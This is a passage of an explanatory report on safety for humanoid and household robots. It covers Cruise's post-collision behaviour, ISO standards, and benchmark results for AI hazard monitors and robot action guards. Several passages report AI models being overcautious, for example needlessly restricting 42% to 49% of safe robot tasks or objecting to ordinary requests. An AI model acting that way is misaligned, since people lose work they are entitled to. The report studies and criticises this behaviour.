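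The threshold formula shows how cautious the car should have been. Suppose that moving with a person underneath does 10,000 units of harm and needlessly blocking a lane does 10. The car should then stay still if the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 10 / 10,010, about 0.1%. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just hit something the size of a person and lost sight of it. But the car followed the rule for the kind of crash it rated most likely, without accounting for the chance that it was wrong.

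After California suspended its permits to operate without a driver, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after more kinds of collision. The company estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, too rarely for ordinary test driving to reveal reliably.

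The factory rule that a person must reset a machine after an emergency stop would have prevented the second injury. A taxi following this rule would have to wait after any impact until a person had looked around and under it, and would sometimes block traffic. The wait would be less disruptive for a humanoid in a warehouse, which can usually stand or sit where it is until a worker arrives.

Digit 5's crouch depends on perception in the same way. Crouching makes a fall less dangerous for people a few steps away, but a worker kneeling behind the robot would be safer if it stayed standing. Staying still can also be wrong. If a robot has pinned someone's hand against a shelf, holding its position keeps pressure on the hand, so the person needs a way to release the robot's arm.

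### The standards for humanoids

Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids. ISO's members pointed out when proposing a new standard for balancing robots that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in factories. They also noted that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
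|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement in the approval phase in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

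The revision of ISO 13482 is the furthest along of the three drafts. ISO registered the final text on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition covers the conditions under which robots and people may touch, and adds information on the reliability of safety functions. The testing company Intertek mentions a 2026 European edition in the description of its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but that is weak evidence that the standard has been published.

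After the committee draft, ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing robots, still needs a wider vote by national standards bodies and final approval. Digit 5, a robot of this type, could therefore go on sale before the standard is finished. ISO also plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace, where many of the decisions about distances and walking routes arise. It is separately drafting ISO 25874, which would set common requirements for robots that the two established standards don't cover.

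Agility is helping to write the standard for balancing robots. The company contributes practical experience, such as the discovery that a lost connection could make a robot fall, but it also gains influence over the test its own product will have to pass. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive in January 2027, so humanoids will have to meet legal safety requirements there even if the standard is not ready.

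In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including standards for testing, safety and ethics, Xinhua reports. The ministry also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, so many robots could be at work before the standards exist. Research on standards also lags. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

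The balancing-robot standard will apply only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a kitchen. Diez told Claims Journal that robots will reach the home by way of industry. Factories are a sensible place to start because employers can train workers and mark out walking routes, but much of that protection will not carry over to homes. A robot that needs 4 metres of clear space would have to stand still whenever anyone entered an ordinary kitchen, and one that helps somebody out of a chair cannot rely on distance to keep them safe.

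## AI models that watch for danger in the home

A factory scanner only has to detect that somebody is close to the robot. At home, people are close to hazards all day, and the danger depends on what they are doing. A child sitting beside an electrical socket is in little danger until she picks up a fork. Smoke alarms, watches and scanners cannot tell these two situations apart, but a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video with text and answers in text, might be able to.

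A vision-language model (VLM) could search a room for hazards, such as a knife within a child's reach, so that somebody can remove them. It could also watch people and raise an alarm when someone is about to get hurt. Watching people is harder because the model has to raise the alarm in time and avoid false alarms.

### A test built from hospital reports

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's test of whether AI models understand physical danger. Its scenarios come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. The researchers took reports from 2023 and adjusted the mix so common injuries would not crowd out rare ones.

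An AI model turned reports into 319 short written scenarios, each with a proposed action that might help, have no effect or make things worse. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother. Each scenario comes with multiple-choice questions about which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action would change the risk, and how severe the injury would be after the action. Five people answered the questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios where the five people's answers differed too much.

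For the video part, Google's Veo 3 model generated 287 realistic clips of 5 to 10 seconds. Five people watched each clip, judged whether it showed a realistic risk of injury, and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. The researchers kept only clips for which these times had a standard deviation below one second. In an example that Google DeepMind published, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds into the video.

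A last moment is useful for scoring, but a real monitor has to recognise the danger earlier:

latest useful detection = last moment to act − model's delay − responder's reaction time

If the model needs 1 second to answer and a parent needs 1.5 seconds to look up and move, the model has to recognise the danger 1 second into the clip, when there may be little to see.

### Better at reading than at watching

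On the written scenarios in September 2025, the leading models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, and whether it would be severe 88.7% of the time. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the injury that might still follow. This weakness matters for any machine that intervenes, because it must choose the right response as well as recognize that a pill can poison a child.

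Accuracy was lower on video than on written scenarios, falling by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40% for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is likely because a model reading a scenario is told that the child has a pill in his mouth, whereas a model watching a video has to pick the pill out from everything else in the room.

In *VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment most accurately. Its estimates were off by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos, compared with about 8% for GPT-5. If both Gemini figures cover the same videos, its estimates in the other 44% were off by 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on average.

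People also disagree about the last moment. If the raters' answers for a clip had a standard deviation of one second, a typical rater would be about 0.8 seconds from the average, so on the most ambiguous clips an error of 0.75 seconds is no worse than a person's. But the models received images from the whole clip and could work backwards from how it ended, which a monitor at home could not do.

Newer results are less detailed. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's robotics models perceive injury risks more accurately than its general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. It gives no absolute scores or timing errors. Google has since added the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), but it tests a robot's own decisions.

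*PaSBench-Video* (2026) shows models each video as it unfolds, so they cannot rely on hindsight. Its 740 videos include a scene from a home-monitoring camera, and some contain no danger. On its strictest measure, a model succeeds only if its first warning comes at the right time and identifies the right risk. The best of 13 models did this only 20.0% of the time. This task is harder than marking a moment in a finished clip, so the figure does not mean that models have become worse since 2025.

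### What an error of one second means

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model that can halt a humanoid when someone comes near, also looks for key moments in video. Hansen and Xu give the example of when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. The model scored 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is not directly comparable with the 0.75 seconds on ASIMOV-2.0, because recognising that a cup is full is different from judging the last chance to prevent an injury. A late alarm is usually worse than an early one, but Hansen and Xu do not say whether the errors were mostly early or late.

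The table assumes that the model is 0.96 seconds late and that everything else happens instantly.

| Event | Time available | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Water on the floor that somebody may slip on | Often minutes | Almost none |
| Coffee reaching the brim at 50 ml per second | None | About 48 ml overflows |
| A cup of hot coffee knocked off a 75 cm table | 0.4 seconds | The cup has already landed |
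| A person toppling over | About 1 second | The person is almost on the floor |
| A call for help after a fall | Minutes | Almost none |

The fall time for the toppling person assumes a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, starting from rest at a lean of 10 degrees. From 20 degrees, the fall takes 0.8 seconds. Real people bend their knees and grab at furniture, but these times are short enough to show that a monitor with an error of about one second cannot catch someone who is already falling.

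The model could still help before or after a fall. A camera could show a spill or a loose rug while there is time to deal with it. It could also show a person lying on the floor who forgot to wear a watch. A watch takes at least about 90 seconds after a fall to place an automatic call, so another second makes no practical difference.

The time a model spends reasoning adds to its timing error. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests simulated delivery robots in a world that keeps moving while the model reasons. In one example, 5.83 seconds passed before the robot began a one-second wait for a pedestrian. That delay is longer than any fall in the home. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists total response time on real robots among the gaps in what existing safety benchmarks measure.

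### Predicting what a person will do

One way to gain time is to predict a person's next action. VLESA, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Mitsubishi Electric, does this with video from the person's point of view, such as smart glasses might record. It first estimates what the person is trying to do, since picking up a knife is normal while cooking but not during an argument. The system works in four steps:

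1. It takes two images per second and gives up to eight of them to a VLM, Llama 4 Scout.
2. The VLM infers the person's goal and predicts one, three or five possible next actions.
3. A smaller model, the safety filter, receives the latest image, the goal and each predicted action, and labels the action safe or unsafe.
4. If every predicted action is unsafe, the system raises a danger alert. Otherwise it can suggest the best safe action.

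Hu and colleagues trained the filter on first-person videos of ordinary activities, treating the recorded actions as safe. To get unsafe examples without hurting anyone, they had a vision-language model (VLM) change details of each action while keeping the image and the goal the same. They rewarded the filter for each correct label. On a separate set of such examples, it recognised 89.4% of the unsafe actions, compared with 35.1% for a general model given only written instructions.

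Their definition of "unsafe" covers more than danger. An action is safe only if it breaks none of 32 rules originally written for robots. These rules prohibit harming people and contaminating food, but also putting the wrong things in a compost bin. A monitor that followed them literally could overreach by raising a danger alert over a plastic fork in the compost.

Hu and colleagues also tested VLESA on 189 ASIMOV-2.0 videos. With one predicted action per image, VLESA raised an alarm at the exact image given in the human answer in 43% of videos, and within half a second of it in 72%. The same system with the general model as its filter did so in 19% and 40%. With three predicted actions per image, VLESA reached 67% and 96%.

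These scores are weak evidence of good timing. A video counts as a success if any alarm goes off within the window, and earlier alarms aren't penalized, so a system that sounded constantly would score 100%. The half-second window contains three images, so random alarms on 43% of images would score 82%, more than VLESA's 72%. Random alarms on 67% of images would score 96%, the same as VLESA with three predictions. By contrast, the general-purpose models in the comparison each had to pick a single moment.

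For the test scores with three predictions, one unsafe prediction was enough to count as an intervention, whereas the alert in step 4 requires all three to be unsafe. The looser rule detects more dangers but would also cause more false alarms.

It is also unclear how many of the 189 videos show a real danger. Hu and colleagues describe the whole video set as unsafe, but Jindal and colleagues count in their appendix 193 videos without a realistic injury and only 94 with one. If those counts are right, at least 95 of the 189 videos contain no realistic injury, and some of VLESA's successes may have been false alarms.

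Judging an action's safety by the person's goal is still a good idea, because the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on that goal. But if the system guesses the goal wrong, it can misjudge the action too. The actions also come from a fixed list of 219 verbs and 407 objects and are always performed by the person wearing the camera, so the system has no way to describe a toddler pulling at a pan handle in front of the wearer.

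Another practical problem is that the filter outputs only yes or no, so it cannot be set to beep at a 1% chance of danger and call for help at 20%. A probability for each action would let the system match its response to the evidence, if the probabilities were accurate.

### Searching a room for hazards

A model that looks for hazards before anyone is exposed to them can take minutes or days to produce a result, rather than fractions of a second. Its findings also let people remove a hazard at the source, which ISO ranks above alarms and automatic stops.

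*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find hazards in a simulated home. The model controls a virtual inspector that can walk, turn, look up or down, and report hazards within a limit of 20 steps. The test has 1,000 tasks in four rooms, each with one to five hazards. The hazards cover fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and dangers to children. Typical examples are paper beside a stove, an appliance in a sink and a kitchen knife on a TV stand. The similarly named *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a different test, of whether models detect unsafe actions by household robots.

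The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of hazards that the inspector reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The latest version of the study includes models from 2026. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for dangers to children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100 |
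| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 11.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 0.6 |
| Small Qwen model | 47.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| Small Qwen model after training | 58.3 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 31.4 |

The human tried only 50 of the tasks, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The human's results also show that the hazards are visible and that 20 steps are enough. The models did best on tripping hazards, where the leading ones had an F1 of about 51%, and did very badly on falling objects.

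Part of the problem is that the models hardly explore. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and taking away its ability to walk lowered its F1 by only 2.4 points. Yao and colleagues think the main weakness is recognising hazards, and their training addresses both problems. They trained the small Qwen model on examples of successful inspections with written reasoning. The reasoning explains why an unchecked area is worth exploring until the first clue to a hazard comes into view, and then why the inspector should go closer to confirm the danger. The trained model walked much more and beat every commercial model, in rooms and with objects it had not seen before.

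It still missed 63% of the hazards. For a household, the misses are probably worse than the false alarms. A resident can read a list of ten suspected hazards in a minute and ignore the four or so that are wrong, but a list that leaves hazards out could make a parent think the rest of the room is safe. People also over-relied on software that marked suspected tumours, as the first section described.

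Whether an object is a hazard can depend on who lives in the home. The benchmark treats a kitchen knife on a TV stand as a danger to children, which makes sense for a family with a toddler but would be a needless warning for a couple without children. A real inspector would need to know about the household, including occasional visitors such as grandchildren.

### False alarms on an ordinary day

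A monitor that watches people all day will see far more safe moments than dangerous ones. *From Sports to Safety* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on how models handle the safe moments. The researchers collected 2,440 real clips of sports accidents and cut them at the first visible sign of trouble. They also collected 448 clips of sport without accidents and cut them at the moment of most vigorous movement, when a false alarm seemed most likely.

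The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models warned of danger. When Qiu and colleagues asked for a neutral description of the situation, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 warned of danger in 59% of the accident clips and 13% of the safe ones, so warnings were about 4.5 times as common in accident clips. When they asked directly whether there was any danger, both figures rose to 88%, and the warnings no longer helped distinguish accident clips from safe ones. The same change raised GPT-5's false alarm rate from 28% to 59%.

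This is a serious problem for a home monitor, because its purpose is to look for danger. Asking the model a neutral question reduces false alarms, but the model also misses more early signs. *PaSBench-Video* found a similar trade-off across models: those that detected a larger share of dangers also tended to have higher false-alarm rates (a correlation of 0.64).

Models also raise false alarms because they react more to which objects are present than to where they are. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether VLMs could tell when a construction worker was in danger of being struck by a machine. On one set of ordinary site photos, a Qwen model flagged 93% of the dangerous scenes but correctly passed only 11% of the safe ones. It judged almost every worker near a machine to be in danger. Kitchens would pose the same difficulty because they always contain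 knives and heat, and often a child. The study recommends testing models with pairs of images that show the same objects in safe and dangerous positions.

More recent models can also be too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly restricted 49% of safe robot tasks shown in single images, and GPT-6 Astra 42%. These decisions were about a robot's own tasks, so the rates could differ for models watching people.

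By a rough calculation, a home monitor would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 12,600 ten-second stretches of video. Jindal and colleagues cite 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023, or roughly one for every two households. Even if all of them had happened at home, a household would go about two years between injuries, which is 6.3 million stretches. With the stove's values from the first section, beeps are worth sounding if at least one in 500 is right. A monitor that detected every injury could then sound about 500 false beeps in those 6.3 million stretches, or five a week. Most injuries are also milder than the burn in the stove example, so the real limit is probably stricter.

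None of the tests comes close to measuring such a rate. ASIMOV-2.0's 193 clips without a realistic injury total about half an hour at most. Even a model that raised no false alarms on them could, with 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to 1.6% per clip, or about 134 false alarms a day. VLESA's filter wrongly labelled 9.8% of safe actions as unsafe, which would mean about 94 false alarms a day if it judged one action a minute for 16 hours.

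As with cameras that look for fire, errors in real homes would come in clusters, so a household could have none for a week and then many in one afternoon. Tests on short, separate clips can't show this pattern. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) is a step towards a better test, since it requires models to follow a continuous video and stay silent when they have nothing relevant to report.

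### From generated clips to real homes

With generated video, researchers can depict accidents without anyone getting hurt, including rare ones that a home camera might not record in decades. Jindal and colleagues removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics.

A clip made to show an accident probably puts the important objects in plain view. A camera on a living-room shelf may see only the back of a child's head, in poor light, with a sofa in the way. The clips also begin seconds before the danger, so a model has little irrelevant activity to sort through. Google's models may have had a further advantage on ASIMOV-2.0, because Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the scenarios and Google's Veo 3 made the videos. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the large differences between models reflect how much video each was trained on.

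Fall detectors that did well on staged falls missed many real ones, and AI models could likewise lose accuracy going from generated clips to real homes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested VLESA on real streaming video, which contains noise and unusual hazards.

None of ASIMOV-2.0, VLESA and HomeSafeBench includes a trial in occupied homes. A sensible first trial would run a monitor silently for several months and have people check the alarms it would have raised. This would measure false alarms without annoying anyone, but the trial would probably need a few hundred homes to record enough injuries to measure how often the monitor misses danger.

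*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model by that name, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. A company that sold the model as a child-safety monitor would be ignoring that instruction.

### The privacy cost of watching

A camera records more about a household than a smoke alarm, which measures particles, or a watch, which measures movement. It records who is at home, what they are wearing, whom they argue with and what medicine they take. At VLESA's two images per second, one camera would produce 172,800 images a day, almost all of which would show nothing dangerous.

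A household loses privacy every day the camera is on, whether or not there is a false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold in the formula reduces false alarms but not this loss of privacy. The household therefore has to decide whether the expected safety benefit justifies having the camera at all, and the answer will differ between a healthy couple and someone with dementia who lives alone and often leaves the stove on.

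A camera in the home often records visitors, carers and children, who have little say in the matter, and an older person may agree to it mainly because a worried relative insists. Falls in the bathroom are dangerous, but few people would want a camera there. A wearable or a floor sensor would reveal much less about the person.

A system that infers intentions creates a record of its guesses in addition to any video. For each judgement, VLESA's VLM outputs its guess at the person's goal and "underlying motivation", along with its reasoning. A log of these guesses would be easier to search than the video, and a wrong guess could harm the person if an insurer or a court took it seriously.

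Processing the video at home would reduce the risk, but it is currently less accurate. A monitor built on Gemini Robotics ER 2, which runs online, would have to send video out of the house. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models, which are suited to running on a device all day, generally scored lower on ASIMOV-2.0. Training for one task can narrow the gap. The small Qwen model that outperformed the commercial models on HomeSafeBench has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its developers intend it to run locally. VLESA's safety filter is even smaller, but the system also needs the much larger Llama 4 Scout to predict actions.

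Local processing does not prevent a manufacturer from storing the video or changing its policy later. A rule requiring immediate deletion, like Europe's for cameras that watch drivers, would help. But nobody could then review a home monitor's false alarms or missed dangers, so a household might want to keep a few seconds of video around each alarm.

A camera can also stay off most of the time. A heat sensor could switch on a kitchen camera only when the stove is unusually hot, and the model could check whether anyone is cooking. A ten-minute inspection for hazards once a week would record about 0.1% as much video as constant monitoring. It would not detect a fall or a child with a pill, but it could find the loose rug or open pill case before either led to an accident, and residents could put away anything private before the inspection began.

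## Checks on a household robot's own actions

Unlike a monitor on a shelf, a household robot can create a danger itself, often while carrying out a harmless request. In an example from *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), someone asks a robot to water a plant on a windowsill, and there is a power strip directly below the pot.

When a robot is asked to water a plant near a power strip, the danger is that water will spill onto the strip. The strip could stay there for years without hurting anyone, and watering a plant at another window is harmless. A robot therefore can't rely on a list of forbidden requests or dangerous objects. If it refused to do anything near a power strip, it couldn't make the watering safe by moving the strip out of the way first.

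### Where a check can sit

Many household robots turn a request into movement in stages. One AI model reads the request and plans the steps. It then passes each step to other software, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions into robot movements. A check can run at any of these stages.

| Stage | What the check examines | In the plant example |
|---|---|---|
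| Instruction | The words of the request | Finds nothing wrong with "water the plant" |
| Plan | The list of steps | Can add "move the power strip", if the planner knows about it |
| Step | One proposed action and the current camera image | Can stop the robot before it pours |
| Movement | Speed, force and position | Keeps the watering can from hitting the window, but ignores where the water goes |

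The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists safety systems that work at different stages of a task. SafeGate screens the request before the robot starts and then monitors the task. Safety Chip compares proposed actions with rules about the order of events, blocks violations and prompts the planner to try again. CORE identifies unsafe regions in the camera image and filters the commands sent to the motors.

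An early check is useful partly because AI models refuse less often as their output gets closer to movement. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a simulation in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as ordinary text requests. They refused 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18% to 19% when they directly set the position of its hand or the angles of its joints. This is probably because models learn to refuse in conversations, which a list of joint angles doesn't resemble. The instructions were harmful in themselves, so the figures don't show how often models would notice a hazard such as the power strip.

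### Judging a scene before acting

EMBGuard is a separate model that checks each step. It receives a camera image and a proposed action, decides whether the action is risky, and describes the hazard. To train it, Choi and colleagues wrote about 2,400 dangerous scenarios, then made versions that changed only the action, such as moving a power strip instead of watering a plant, and versions that removed only the hazard. This produced 15,100 pairs of images and actions, about half of them safe, so the model could not succeed by reacting to objects alone.

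The results on real photographs are poor. The test has 329 pairs, 179 of them risky, so calling every pair risky would be right 54.4% of the time. The larger EMBGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, was right 54.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, at 58.4%, but it called 83.3% of the safe actions risky. People scored 85.6% on a sample of 40 pairs. EMBGuard scored 71.2% on computer-generated images like those in its training data, so much of what it learned did not carry over to real photographs.

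HomeGuard, from Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), starts from photographs of real rooms. An AI model edits each photograph to add a hazard, such as a metal bowl in a microwave, and often makes a safe counterpart, such as a ceramic bowl in the microwave. The training set has 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones. HomeGuard must draw boxes around the objects the robot will handle, and any others that could make the task dangerous, before it judges the risk. This should keep it from judging a task unsafe just because it involves a microwave.

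The table shows results on 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes. This test set is called HomeSafe-Bench but is unrelated to the video test of the same name described below.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0% | 13.1% |
| HomeGuard, 4 billion parameters | 90.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 55.2% |
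| Qwen model before HomeGuard training, 8 billion parameters | 67.6% | 32.6% |

Rewarding accurate boxes seems to reduce false alarms. When the researchers trained the smaller version without that reward, it still flagged 91% of the unsafe scenes, but its false alarm rate rose from 22% to 42%.

HomeGuard's advantage is probably smaller on scenes made by a different process, because its training and test scenes came from the same one. On two tests by other researchers, the larger version flagged 78% and 81% of the unsafe cases, but also 25% and 31% of the safe ones.

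Even with a false-alarm rate of 13.1%, a robot that received 30 safe requests a day would object to about four of them, which users would find hard to tolerate. If one request in 100 were dangerous, only about one objection in 15 would be to a dangerous request. HomeGuard also takes about 10 seconds per scene, which is acceptable before a task but too slow before every step. EMBGuard takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds.

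Both guards can also miss hazards outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove, an example given by Choi and colleagues. HomeGuard analyzes still images and doesn't account for people moving around. Neither team has tested its guard on a physical robot.

### Reducing the risk at the right moment

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticizes earlier safeguards for stopping the task along with the unsafe action. If a robot is asked to water a plant near a power strip, a guard that only blocks actions would leave the plant dry. A useful robot would move the power strip first and then water the plant.

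*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests whether AI models can handle risks at the right point in a household task. It has 161 simulated tasks with 388 risks, each with a condition that the robot must meet before or after a particular step. For example, the robot must wipe a dirty plate before putting an apple on it, and turn off the stove after cooking. The timing matters because a robot could put the apple on the dirty plate, take it off, clean the plate and put the apple back. Checking only the final scene would miss the contamination because the plate would be clean by then.

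The researchers gave the models three kinds of help: a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, or the exact safety conditions. Each cell in the table shows the share of tasks completed, then the share completed without breaking any safety condition.

| Model | General reminder | Lists risks first | Knows the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
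| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.2% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

On average across all 16 models, listing the risks first raised the share of safety conditions met by 9.3 percentage points but lowered the share of tasks completed by 9.4 points. The drop in completed tasks varied a lot between models. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks and no more of them safely, though the share it completed unsafely fell from 47.5% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only slightly fewer tasks, and more of them safely.

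The models' main weakness was failing to notice risks. With only a general reminder about safety, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% of the safety conditions that applied after a step but only 30.3% of those that applied before one. A robot can work out from its own list of actions that it left the stove on, but it has to look at the room to notice a bottle of oil beside the burner. GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks safely once it knew the safety conditions.

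A guard can supply some of that missing information. When HomeGuard gave a Qwen planner the risks and their locations, the planner completed 73.9% of the IS-Bench tasks, up from 61.4%, and the share it completed safely rose from 29.5% to 45.7%. Specific advice therefore improved safety without the drop in task completion that caution usually causes. But the planner still broke a safety condition in about four in ten of the tasks it completed. HomeGuard and IS-Bench also share several researchers, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

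A guard's mistaken warning can make the robot fix the wrong problem. Choi and colleagues gave planners the output of several guards at risky moments in IS-Bench. The planners chose the same remedy as people in 90.4% of cases when the guard identified both the hazard and the type of risk correctly, but in only 28.4% when it got both wrong. In one example, a kettle stood on a wet sink and the guard warned of slipping instead of electric shock, so the planner decided to wipe the sink.

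EMBGuard also gave many false alarms in this setting. The larger version flagged 71.7% of the risky steps, but only about a quarter of its flags were right. GPT-5.1 flagged 64.2%, and 29% of its flags were right. EMBGuard's advantage is therefore its small size more than its accuracy.

IS-Bench includes only changes the robot causes. In a real kitchen, a child could put the power strip back while the robot was filling the watering can. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

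### Watching the robot as it moves

A robot can approve a safe plan and then carry it out badly, for example by knocking over a vase. HomeSafe-Bench, a video test by Pu and colleagues, measures whether a model detects the danger in time. It has 438 clips of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a simulator and others from Google's video generator Veo 3.1. The clips cover six areas of the home, including the bedroom and balcony but not the kitchen.

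People marked four moments in each clip: the first visible sign of danger, the point of no return, the impact, and a deadline for intervening 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. An alert gets a full score if it comes between the first sign and the deadline.

Pu and colleagues also built a monitor, HD-Guard, that combines a fast model with a slow one:

1. The fast model looks at one image per second and labels it green, yellow or red.
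2. Green means that the robot can continue.
3. Yellow means possible danger. The fast model then looks at five images per second, and the slow model starts reasoning about what could go wrong.
4. Red stops the robot immediately, even if the slow model hasn't finished.

This arrangement uses the slow reasoning only for doubtful cases. The table shows when each system raised its alert, as a share of all the clips.

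| System | Before any sign of danger | In time | Up to 0.2 s late | After the point of no return | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 11.9% | 15.8% | 32.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

HD-Guard raised an alert in 86.5% of the clips, but the alert came in time in only 15.1% of all clips. The "missed" category apparently includes alerts after the impact, because only 13.5% of the clips had no alert. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, alerted in time more often, but in over half of the clips it raised the alarm before any danger was visible.

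Delay makes HD-Guard's results worse. It takes 3.10 seconds on average to respond, half as long as a larger model in the same comparison but over 15 times the 0.2 seconds that the deadline allows. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard tends to react 2.39 seconds early, which offsets the delay. But it is still about 0.7 seconds late on average, and some of the early alerts came before any visible danger. An early alert in one clip also does not make up for a late one in another.

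Every clip contains a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often HD-Guard would stop a robot that was working safely. Pu and colleagues use "false alarm" to mean an alert that comes too early. The slow model receives only the last two images, and in one case it missed a danger because the crucial evidence had appeared earlier.

### Refusing a movement and asking for help

Some robots use a reasoning model to supervise the VLA that moves them. The reasoning model starts a movement by sending a command known as a tool call. Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test whether such a supervisor makes safe decisions. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that the new benchmark measures:

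- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits, such as a limit on how much it may lift
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible or too unlike its training
- asking a person for help when the instruction is ambiguous or the scene is uncertain

The third ability matters because a VLA may produce a movement for almost any instruction, including one it cannot carry out. Parada says the benchmark also measures whether the supervisor can predict that a task is impossible.

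Google DeepMind's announcements include no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. Hansen and Xu and the company's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 both refer readers to a separate safety report. The improvements the company advertises for that model come from other tests, which measure how well it follows safety instructions and detects people nearby. A useful score would count needless refusals and questions as well as missed dangers, because a supervisor that refused everything would never break an operating limit.

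Asking the owner is often the best choice for a household robot because many of its tasks can wait. Suppose that pouring water onto a power strip does 1,000 units of harm, needlessly refusing to water a plant does 10, and asking a question does 1. If the owner always answers correctly, asking is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 90%. But if the robot asks about every task, the owner may start to say yes without looking, and asking then offers no protection.

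### A simple monitor with the last word

When a controller is too complex to verify, engineers can also put a much simpler monitor between it and the motors. The monitor checks only a few measurements, so engineers can test it thoroughly. If a movement the controller proposes would break a limit, the monitor changes it or hands control to a backup that stops the robot. Digit 5's separate safety controller and the fighter jets' Auto GCAS both follow this approach.

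The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. As with a factory arm, the distance the robot's arm travels during the reaction and the braking must not exceed the distance to the person. If the person stands still, the monitor takes r seconds to react and the brakes slow the arm at a rate a, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a² × r² + 2 × a × distance) − a × r

The table assumes brakes that slow the arm at 2 m/s². It compares a simple monitor's reaction time of 0.1 seconds with the response times of the larger EMBGuard model and HD-Guard.

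| Distance to the person | Simple monitor (0.1 s) | EMBGuard (0.72 s) | HD-Guard (3.10 s) |
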